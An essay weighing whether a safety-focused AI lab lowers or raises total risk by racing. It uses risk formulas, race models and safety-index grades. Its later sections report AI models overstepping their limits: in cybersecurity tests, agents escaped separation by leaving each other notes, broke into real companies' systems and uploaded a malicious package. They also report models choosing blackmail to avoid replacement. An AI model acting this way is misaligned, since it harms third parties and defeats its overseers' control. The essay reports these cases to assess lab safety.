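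The five-lab example shows how weak A's confidence is as evidence when four mistaken labs are equally confident. It doesn't require A to assume that its rivals would stop, so it differs from the old question "What if everyone did that?", which Glover rejects. He argues that a full description of the chemist's choice includes the fact that someone else would take the job, and that the question then gives the same answer as asking what happens if the chemist alone accepts. If the question leaves out what others will do, it can lead to disastrous choices, such as a country disarming alone in front of armed enemies.

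A lab can do some good without being the most careful. If B were as careful as A, it would lower the risk from 20.5% to 20% by joining, and both labs would be right to build. A third careful lab would make no difference, and a fourth would raise the risk, since most of the labs it might beat would already be careful. The example also depends on how much each competitor adds to the risk, and if each added more than two percentage points, even A would raise the risk by joining.

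The example shows that Anthropic needs evidence that outsiders can check and that a careless lab could not produce equally well, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is B.

### Nobody elected them

Jim had something that no AI lab has. The villagers understood the captain's offer and were begging him to accept it.

The people whom AI puts at risk have given no such permission. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation of AI and 63% favored a pause in AI development and data center construction so that safeguards could be put in place. The poll doesn't show that the public wants a careful lab to withdraw alone, but it makes it hard for a lab to claim that it builds with the public's approval.

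Austin was responding to Altman's statement that the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Amodei has conceded the same about himself. Fortune (2025) reports that when Anderson Cooper of CBS News asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." In the same interview, he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. A few months later, he said there was "a certain randomness" to who ends up leading, according to Fortune (2026).

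This objection would hold even if a lab's calculations were correct. Operating on a patient against her will wrongs her even if the operation goes well.

Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, makes a related case against Amodei. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned. That is too strong, since Karpf himself says that regulation shapes market incentives, and a good law could bring the two closer. But he is right that Amodei, however sincere, cannot be trusted to write that law for himself.

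Karpf focuses on embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who Amodei wants to have employee-like access to labs. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose enormous fines. He also asks who would pay the inspectors. He argues that they won't be independent if people invested in Anthropic pay them, and that if they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the lab. He expects the result to look like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

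Amodei answers the charge that nobody chose him by saying that somebody has to decide before governments do. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a day to say hello. Nobody elected Anthropic's rivals either, and the public would not gain a vote if Anthropic closed. This is a good reply to the view that a lack of authority forbids a lab to act at all. When a bus driver faints, a passenger may take the wheel without asking the others, but he should steer for the side of the road and hand over to a qualified driver as soon as one appears. Similarly, labs that rely on this reply can claim only temporary authority, and they have to help somebody replace them.

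Amodei accepts some of this. In the essay that Karpf attacked, he called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies and wrote that society "must have a say" in how AI is used. Karpf is therefore unfair to say that Amodei simply trusts the industry to regulate itself. In November, Amodei included embedded evaluators in his proposals for legislation and said that Anthropic had started working with some. He also noted that a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended similar steps across the industry. Karpf's point about enforcement still holds, because without a law, a company can send away the inspectors it invited in.

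A government that replaced the labs may have its own reasons to race, but other replacements are possible. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes that a citizens' assembly set the pace of frontier AI development. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the labs and national governments. This answers the objection about consent more directly than a regulator would. But governments would probably still have to enforce the assembly's decisions, so its independence would be hard to preserve.

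### When the defense holds

Taken together, these arguments allow a lesser-evil defense under four conditions.

The argument justifies building only if the alternative really is worse and taking part makes it less likely or less harmful. The older chemist knew what kind of man would get the job if George refused it. A lab likewise has to say which rivals it means, what they would do without it, and how its presence changes that. Whether today's labs can do this is a factual question that moral argument cannot settle.

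The agent must also do no more harm than the purpose requires. Lösener's clauses narrowing the Nuremberg Laws are far easier to defend than any persecution he drafted beyond what he needed to keep his influence. If a lab can do its safety research and influence its rivals from just behind the frontier, it has no excuse for the danger it adds by pushing further. The presence version of the leadership claim can meet this condition more easily than the lead version.

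The agent must also work to end the situation that makes the lesser evil necessary. Arendt allows that staying in office might have made political sense if the officials had tried to overthrow Hitler early on, but most of those who used the excuse were not conspirators. Luban likewise thinks that only continual effort to do good or prevent evil justifies staying. He warns of what James Thomson, an official who resigned over the Vietnam War, called the "effectiveness trap". Officials kept quiet on one issue to preserve their influence for the next, and some never used that influence. A lab can fall into the same trap by protecting its lead for some later moment when safety will matter more. Anthropic admits in its constitution that a wiser civilization would develop AI differently, and this commits it to seeking those better conditions, even if it would lose its lead under them.

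Finally, the agent should accept outside restraint. A lab can't tell from its own conviction whether it is A or B, and nobody gave it the right to decide for everyone else, so it needs somebody who can check its claims and overrule it. Voluntary inspections only partly meet this condition, because a lab has the most reason to end them when the inspectors find a problem that would be expensive to fix.

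## Whether a careful competitor lowers or raises the total risk

Amodei thinks a company run on his plan makes the world safer, and Zarkesh came to doubt that Anthropic does so. Both value Anthropic's safety research, so they disagree about whether the good a careful lab does outweighs the harm it does by joining the race. A short formula shows where they could differ.

### A formula for the total risk

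Let r_o be the counterfactual risk, the one without the careful lab. If the careful lab joins, it has some chance, q, of leading when it matters, which is when somebody first builds AI powerful enough to cause the catastrophe. The risk in that case is r_c. If a rival leads instead, it may have copied some of the careful lab's practices, and d is the share of the rivals' risk that copying removes. Finally, an extra competitor may make everyone hurry, leaving less time for safety work. The multiplier a stands for the effect of that lost time. The total risk R is then:

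R = a × [q × r_c + (1 − q) × (1 − d) × r_o]

The careful lab makes the world safer if R is less than r_o.

Nobody knows the true values, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose r_o is 20%, r_c is 10%, q is 0.4 and d is 0.1. If the careful lab causes no loss of time, a is 1 and R is 14.8%, so the lab has removed about a quarter of the risk. If the lost time makes a catastrophe 50% more likely, a is 1.5 and R is 22.2%, which is higher than the 20% risk without the lab. The lab leaves the total risk unchanged when a is about 1.35.

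Changing one figure at a time shows how much depends on each.

| Illustrative case | Risk if no time is lost | Break-even value of a |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 14.8% | 1.35 |
| The careful lab never leads (q = 0) | 18% | 1.11 |
| It usually leads (q = 0.8) | 11.6% | 1.72 |
| It is no safer than its rivals were (r_c = 20%) | 18.8% | 1.06 |
| Rivals copy nothing (d = 0) | 16% | 1.25 |
| Copying halves the rivals' risk (d = 0.5) | 10% | 2 |

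A lab that never leads can help only if other labs copy it, so it lowers the total risk only if it speeds up AI development very little. This seems to count against the presence version of the leadership claim, but a lab that hangs back probably also adds less speed. Testing the lead version requires a separate comparison between a lab that pushes ahead and the same lab staying just behind. If pushing raises its chance of leading from 10% to 40%, the risk falls from 17.2% to 14.8% before counting lost time. Pushing then lowers the total risk only if the lost time raises everyone's risk by less than about 16% in relative terms.

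Copying also makes it less important who leads. If rivals copied enough to halve their risk, they would be as safe as the careful lab, and the world would gain nothing from the careful lab beating them. So the safety case for winning the race to the top gets weaker as the race works better. Amodei could answer that rivals copy more from a leader.

People who disagree about the leadership claim often dispute different terms. Anthropic's defenders think that r_c is well below r_o, that rivals copy a good deal, and that one more lab speeds up development only slightly. Critics who regard the warnings as moral cover doubt that r_c is much lower than r_o, because they don't think the lab's fear guides its conduct. If Zarkesh is right about bias, staff who want to lead will overestimate r_o and underestimate a. Someone who rejects the replacement argument could accept every figure and still object,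 since a lower total doesn't by itself give a company the right to impose the risk.

The formula is too simple in several ways. Its terms affect one another, because a lab that pushes harder raises both its chance of leading and the amount of time everyone loses. A careful lab could also make rivals' AI less dangerous without being copied. Amodei writes that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. The multiplier could even fall below 1 if the careful lab helped arrange a slowdown that would not have happened without it. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has so far done the opposite, hampering national and international cooperation with its "dogmatic and hawkish" views of its competitors and China.

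The formula also leaves out the benefits of having AI sooner, which matter a great deal to Amodei, and the harm a careful lab might do by becoming too powerful.

### What a lost year costs

If an extra year or two would reduce the risk as much as Amodei thinks, losing a year or two must greatly increase it. The more a lab's leaders value that time, the more they should worry that their lab has shortened it. Suppose each year of preparation cuts the risk by a third. Each lost year then multiplies the risk by 1.5, and the lab in the example does more harm than good if it brings the critical moment forward by more than about nine months. If a year of preparation cuts the risk by only a tenth, that threshold rises to nearly three years.

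A defender can reply that some years are more useful than others. If Anthropic brought every generation of models forward by one year, researchers would still have as long to study each generation as before. The lost year would come from the early period, when Amodei thinks nobody could have used a pause well. That is a fair point about technical research, but legislators and diplomats would also lose the year, and they could have used it even without capable models to study.

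A lab does more damage if it shortens the gap between model generations, because researchers then have less time with the models most worth studying. By this reasoning, Anthropic's effect on the speed of the field matters more in 2026 than it did in 2022.

### The race to the precipice

The best-known mathematical treatment of this problem is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It predates every lab in the dispute except DeepMind and models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

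Each team has a capability between zero and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. It also chooses a level of safety between 0, no precautions, and 1, complete safety. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, there is a disaster. Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

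"Racing to the Precipice" looks for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If all n teams choose the same safety level, s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/µ. It also loses ε/n, because a disaster is more likely if it wins. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(e × n). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

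More teams mean less safety because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one that causes the disaster. Its own precautions then seem less important to it, while the advantage from skipping them stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. With µ at 2 and e at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

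| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

When every team's capability is known, adding a third team raises the risk from 42% to 53%, while adding a fifth raises it only from 61% to 67%. A new entrant therefore adds the most risk when there are few competitors.

The one exception is that extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

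Knowledge of rivals is dangerous because it can make the leading team take fewer precautions. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a comfortable lead takes full precautions, while one with a rival close behind takes almost none. This supports the lead version of the claim because it gives a reason to want one team well ahead. But a new team tends to narrow the lead. The average lead is a third of the whole range of capability with two teams and a sixth with five.

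The main weakness of applying the model in "Racing to the Precipice" to Anthropic is that all the teams in the model share the same values, while the leadership claim depends on one of them being different. A team that did not mind who succeeded would choose complete safety, and would lose to a reckless team unless it was much more capable. A defender could therefore use the same assumptions to argue that careful labs need the best researchers and the most computing power. But while it competed, the careful team would still be one more rival for the others to beat. The teams also cannot copy each other's safety methods, so the race to the top cannot work in this model. "Racing to the Precipice" mainly recommends reducing enmity and encouraging teams to merge. OpenAI's old promise to stop competing and assist a careful project fits that advice much better than founding another lab does.

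Later research found that some of these results depend on how the race works. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, adds luck to the model, so that the best score improves a team's odds without guaranteeing that it wins. In this version, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more decisive. Learning about rivals can lower or raise the danger, because teams take fewer risks when they learn that they are unevenly matched and more when they learn that they are close. It raises the danger overall only if a small lead is decisive enough. This weakens the earlier argument for secrecy, an argument that would count against opening labs to inspection.

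*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts, varies the length of a simulated race in which developers imitate whoever is doing best. If the race is short, those who ignore safety win, and the rest learn to ignore it too. In a longer race, there is time for setbacks and penalties to hurt the developers who ignore safety. Amodei's theory also relies on rivals imitating success, so if the decisive period of AI development lasts only months, they may imitate whoever skipped the tests.

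None of these papers fitted its equations to data from AI companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. They are still a reason to ask how close the leading labs are, how much they distrust one another, and how many there are.

### Has Anthropic sped up the race?

Anthropic's clearest early act of restraint was to hold back the first Claude in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and set off the commercial boom. If Anthropic had released Claude first, the boom might have started some months earlier, so the company deserves credit for waiting. But the episode shows that one lab can delay the boom only briefly when another is about to release something similar. Defenders of the claim can cite it as evidence that others would build anyway. It is not evidence of how Anthropic affected the pace of AI development after 2023, when the company became a major seller of AI.

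Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has since "significantly accelerated the AI race". He says it pushed the frontier forward after first intending only to stay near it, helped Chinese developers through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), and put pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement.

He does not estimate how much time was lost because of any of this. For distillation, the answer depends on the next-best model. If Claude had not existed, Chinese developers could have copied a model from OpenAI or Google, so Anthropic is responsible only for the difference in quality. Competitive pressure is harder to dismiss in this way, because a company with one close rival can sometimes wait, and it has less freedom to do so with two. But Zarkesh saw that pressure mainly from Anthropic's side.

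Some critics blame Anthropic's founders for starting the race while they were still at OpenAI. Four of them co-wrote *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which showed that language models improve predictably with more data, more computing power and greater size. Any company that read it had a reason to build bigger models. Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025), describes how Amodei wanted to train GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer. Some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually, but Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible and wait before releasing the result. He wanted GPT-3 to be as large as possible to increase the company's lead.

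OpenAI's early attempt to gain a lead for the sake of safety is not an encouraging precedent, because its lead showed competitors what to build. According to Hao, GPT-3 prompted researchers at Google and Meta to press for more resources, and interest grew in China as well.

There is a good case that somebody else would soon have done the same, because the ideas were already public. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design GPT models are based on, in 2017. Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published similar findings about scaling that same year. Hao answers that other companies were unwilling to pay to pursue these ideas. Google's leaders did not act on a proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them, and she concludes that no other company would have spent so much so early.

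Hao has the better argument about the period before ChatGPT, because buying ten thousand chips to test an idea costs far more than having the idea. But that part of the record concerns the time Anthropic's founders spent at OpenAI, so it does not belong in a comparison of the world with and without Anthropic. It is better evidence about the founders' judgment, since they seem to have underestimated how quickly a lead would attract imitators.

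By the time Anthropic began selling Claude in 2023, Google, Microsoft and Meta were already spending heavily, so one more company probably had less effect on the overall pace. But only a few labs compete at the frontier, where the race model predicts that an extra team does the most harm. My best estimate from this evidence is that Anthropic's entry sped up development by some months, but no public source supports a particular number.

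### Gaining a lead in order to spend it

If a careful lab can't slow its rivals, it might still get far enough ahead to stop and work on safety before they catch up. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, defends a version of this as a fallback. He would prefer a global pause, ideally lasting decades, which he calls Plan A. If that proves impossible, Plan C is for the leading companies that take alignment seriously to pause together for as long as their joint lead allows. They would spend that time on alignment research, then release a hopefully aligned superintelligence just before less careful companies overtook them.

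Alexander thinks the companies should stop as late as possible, because they could then use nearly superintelligent AI systems to help with the research. A month of such help might be worth more than a year of work with today's models. He admits that the plan is dangerous. He is arguing against a view he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), which holds that a careful company must stop regardless of what its rivals do.

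In the pseudonymous essay *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) attributes a riskier plan to Anthropic. CA23 infers from the company's behavior that Anthropic intends to race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, use its lead to work on alignment, and then finish the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. The last step would be a gamble on a "pivotal act", a drastic intervention meant to secure the world against further danger from AI.

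Amodei does not describe his strategy this way, and the pivotal act is CA23's inference. In an essay published the day after CA23's, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement. Anthropic does promise in its safety policy to delay in some circumstances if it has a significant lead, which resembles the middle part of the plan.

CA23 calls the strategy deeply flawed but first makes a serious effort to defend it. It says that lasting safety from AI is very hard to achieve and that few people have set out a complete plan for achieving it. It also says that Anthropic's models are obviously better behaved than OpenAI's in ordinary use, that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. Better-behaved models and improved safety practices among competitors would lower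 r_c and raise d in the formula. But good behavior in ordinary use is limited evidence about how a system capable of causing a catastrophe would behave, and Anthropic doesn't need to be first to influence policy.

Two other points in the defense depend on bigger assumptions. CA23 says the strategy might be the best one available if the risk of misalignment is negligible. That may be true, but that assumption removes much of the danger that was supposed to justify a careful lab's lead. CA23 also suggests that people today are not very moral, which could be a reason for Anthropic to gather power. But anyone who distrusts humanity should hesitate to make an exception for Anthropic.

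The most practical objection is that Anthropic may have hardly any lead to use. CA23 predicts a lead of less than a month, and public test scores suggest this is realistic. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI models into a single Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, two points more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5, with a Google model close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

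Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. Eight days later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither model did Epoch's own work tasks to the standard Epoch sets for an employee, so the time when a lead would matter most may still be ahead.

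The best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is about four months of ordinary progress. OpenAI could not have done four months' work in eight days, so it must have had its model nearly ready when Anthropic released Fable 5.2. The apparent lead therefore mostly reflected release dates. A lab may also be further ahead than its products suggest. Anthropic, for example, has delayed the wider release of its Mythos-class models.

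There is also no single agreed ranking of the labs. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) still put Fable 5.2 ahead overall on 17 November, but OpenAI led on tests of robotics and scientific research workflows. A lab planning to use up its lead has to know which abilities count and whether its rivals have better models they haven't released.

If a year of preparation cuts the risk by a third, as in the earlier example, an extra month reduces a 10% risk to about 9.7%. Alexander would say that a month just before dangerous AI arrives would reduce the risk by far more than that, and he may be right. But if the lab sped up the whole field by three months to gain a one-month lead, its plan lowers the total risk only if that month reduces the risk by more than the three lost months would have.

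If several labs paused together, it could take much longer for others to catch up. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, match the cybersecurity scores of the top closed models from six or seven months earlier. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stopped at the same time, their joint lead over the developers of open-weight models might be closer to half a year than to a month. The lead might grow, since developers who rely on distillation would have no new models to copy. But the labs would need to trust one another, and Anthropic's case for pushing ahead depends largely on distrusting the others.

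A lab that uses its lead to delay training may also do little to delay dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed the company's broader steps but estimated that a six-week delay of this kind would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026), he says this is a median estimate and probably a little too low. The effect is small because other research continues during the delay.

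Anthropic has also agreed to try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help build the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. During the wait, researchers could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Lifland likewise expects a legal wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. These forecasts share the same underlying assumptions, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Even the 126-day delay is well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

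A company might also fail to stop when the time came. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, points out that a promise to pause under certain conditions requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies tend not to do. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving 2026) proposes that a lab stop capabilities research now, on its own terms, and resume if nobody follows. The lab would move staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. It would lose some ground but learn how its rivals respond. Karnofsky worries that they would merely exploit the pause, and a short pause could test that prediction while limiting how much ground the lab loses.

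Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin 2026) that the reasoning behind Plan C is in practice the same as that behind openly nationalist plans to win the race: AI is dangerous, "we are the good guys", and so we should accelerate. He also objects with Alexander's own earlier argument that good people should favor methods such as logical debate, which work better for those who are right, over violence, which works equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks racing for a lead is like violence in this respect. Every lab and every country can race with equal conviction, and each one that does makes the others hurry, though they cannot all end up with a lead.

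Unlike the nationalist version, Alexander's plan includes a commitment to stop near the end. This helps only if the companies keep the commitment and have enough time left for it to make a difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep building something that might kill everyone, and with a lead this short, that burden is hard to meet. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. If he is right, no company can get far enough ahead to slow down for that long, and only an international agreement can provide the necessary time.

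## Whether the warning labs are safer and whether rivals copy them

A careful lab that cannot build a long lead can still make the world safer in two ways. It can build safer AI than its rivals would have, which lowers r_c in the formula for total risk, or it can get those rivals to copy its precautions, which raises d. Nobody has measured either number, but there is public evidence on both.

### First in a weak class

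The broadest comparison of AI companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, has publicly attacked Anthropic, so it has little reason to flatter the company. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Robert Trager, co-author of the 2024 paper on technology races.

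The experts considered 37 indicators in six domains: how a company assesses risk, what harm its products do now, what its written safety framework requires, how it governs itself, how much information it shares, and how it plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities ("existential safety"). They graded against fixed standards, so all nine companies could have earned an A. The table also gives the scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published a year earlier. The highest possible score is 4.3.

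| Company | Score, summer 2025 | Score, summer 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F |
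| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

Anthropic's first place supports its claim to be more careful than its rivals, at least in ways that outsiders can see. Its advantage over OpenAI, the company its founders left, was largest in governance, where Anthropic got a B and OpenAI a C. But the two companies tied at C+ for assessing risk and at D+ for existential safety. Existential safety is the domain most directly relevant to the leadership claim, which is about preventing a catastrophe.

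The best company in this group is still far from adequate. Reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" for extremely capable AI, and one called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". The institute also reports criticism that companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives when they are only marginally safer on the largest risks. If that is right, r_c is close to r_o, and a careful lab has to do most of its good by getting rivals to copy it.

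A company's warnings about AI are a poor guide to its conduct. Musk founded xAI after warning about AI for years, but the reviewers found no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team. Meta, which has not built its reputation on such warnings, scored twice as high.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrank from 0.54 points to 0.38 in a year, and its lead over Google DeepMind shrank from 0.88 to 0.65. A race to the top would narrow the gaps this way, but the institute also changed some of its indicators, and xAI's score nearly halved. Since the December 2025 edition, four of the eight companies graded both times have dropped a grade or more, and only Meta has improved. One of the four, OpenAI, missed a C+ by 0.02 points.

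The Index mostly measures what companies disclose, so a secretive lab with excellent precautions would score badly. The institute cannot check most of the companies' claims, knows little about how well they protect their models from theft, and admits that it may undervalue safety culture. Its evidence also stops at 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect what several labs disclosed that summer.

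### Break-ins during tests

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google said that their models had entered other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In a typical test, a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of information. OpenAI and Anthropic had left off some of the safeguards they apply to released models to measure what the models could do without them.

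OpenAI's case was the most serious. OpenAI (2026) disclosed it on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face reported a break-in by an unidentified AI agent, and later published a fuller account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had been leaving notes for one another in a shared software store since May. They used previously unknown security flaws to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for answers to the test. They also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

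OpenAI had missed a chance to stop this. One of its teams noticed the agents' messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant that activity was. OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

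Anthropic began looking for similar cases two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. Its prompts had told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company and kept attacking it. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and 15 real systems installed it. A third, unreleased model stopped when it realized its target was real.

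At first, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It revised that view in September, after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence. Anthropic now thinks its models interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and were reckless about the harm they might do. Mythos 5 kept attacking when researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

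The misconfiguration does not explain everything that Mythos 5 did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the model took unauthorized actions online. The testers had deliberately given it internet access.

Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. Its model had exploited a security flaw in another company's service, according to a statement quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Google waited until 18 September, when it confirmed a newspaper report that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Irregular as saying it notified the relevant labs in late July, so Google seems to have known for about seven weeks. The model stopped each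 time it realized it had accessed a real company, according to a Google statement in The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

### Why the incidents are hard to count

OpenAI had the worst case, but a simple count would give it only one incident, the same as Meta, compared with three for Google and four for Anthropic, including one Anthropic found in August. The labs also counted different things. Anthropic treated four attacks on the same company as one incident, while Google's figure is a number of companies. OpenAI's single incident included Hugging Face's servers, an application on another cloud platform, and accounts on several other services. OpenAI has separately mentioned a few accounts that its models used in other tests, and The Straits Times reports that OpenAI, too, has disclosed incidents linked to Irregular.

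The number of incidents found also depends on how thoroughly a lab searches, so a low count could mean either that its models are safe or that its search was limited. Anthropic missed some of the relevant records in its first search and found the fourth incident only while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the outside testing organization. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Google's and Meta's reported statements give no comparable figures.

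Irregular's mistake affected models from several labs, so it was close to a common test. By the labs' own accounts, Gemini behaved better than Claude. It stopped in all three of its cases, while only one of the three Claude models in Anthropic's first report did. But the exercises were not identical, and Google's account is a few sentences from an executive. Anthropic's first account was more favorable to its models than its second. When its researchers reran the case in which Claude had stopped, the model usually kept attacking. Google's account might also change if outsiders examined the transcripts.

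The incidents are therefore better evidence that Anthropic is open about its failures than that its models are safer. It searched its records before any of the affected organizations complained, published one of the worst transcripts, corrected its own reassuring conclusion, and agreed to give METR wide access. OpenAI deserves similar credit for publishing a long technical report and letting METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate. Openness helps other labs avoid the same mistakes, but it does not by itself keep a model contained.

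### The same tests for several labs

Running the same test on every lab's models avoids the problem of unequal disclosure. The Index includes several standard tests of this kind, which measure behavior such as honesty and refusing harmful requests. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, while Mistral and DeepSeek did much worse. Reviewers cautioned that passing these tests shows only "basic functionality".

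Anthropic has done less well on tests of misalignment. In June 2025 it gave 16 models from several developers its fictional office scenario, in which a model can use blackmail to avoid being replaced. In the main version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96% of the time, compared with 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta.

Two months later, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which were trained to reason at length, behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely than Claude to help with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models kept to their developer's instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini.

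These models are all several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of which lab has the safest model today. They do show that in 2025 the lab with the strongest reputation for safety had no consistent advantage in alignment. Anthropic's own findings are especially credible because they went against its interests.

### How safety frameworks spread

Defenders of the race to the top can point to the spread of written safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs, and each level had its own requirements for security and testing.

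OpenAI announced on 26 October that it was forming a team to prepare for catastrophic risks and writing a policy of its own. On 18 December it published the first version of that policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI would rate each model from low to critical in four areas, including cybersecurity and help with building weapons, and release only those that rated medium or lower once safeguards were in place. On 17 May 2024, Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, which also listed dangerous capabilities and the protections that should accompany them.

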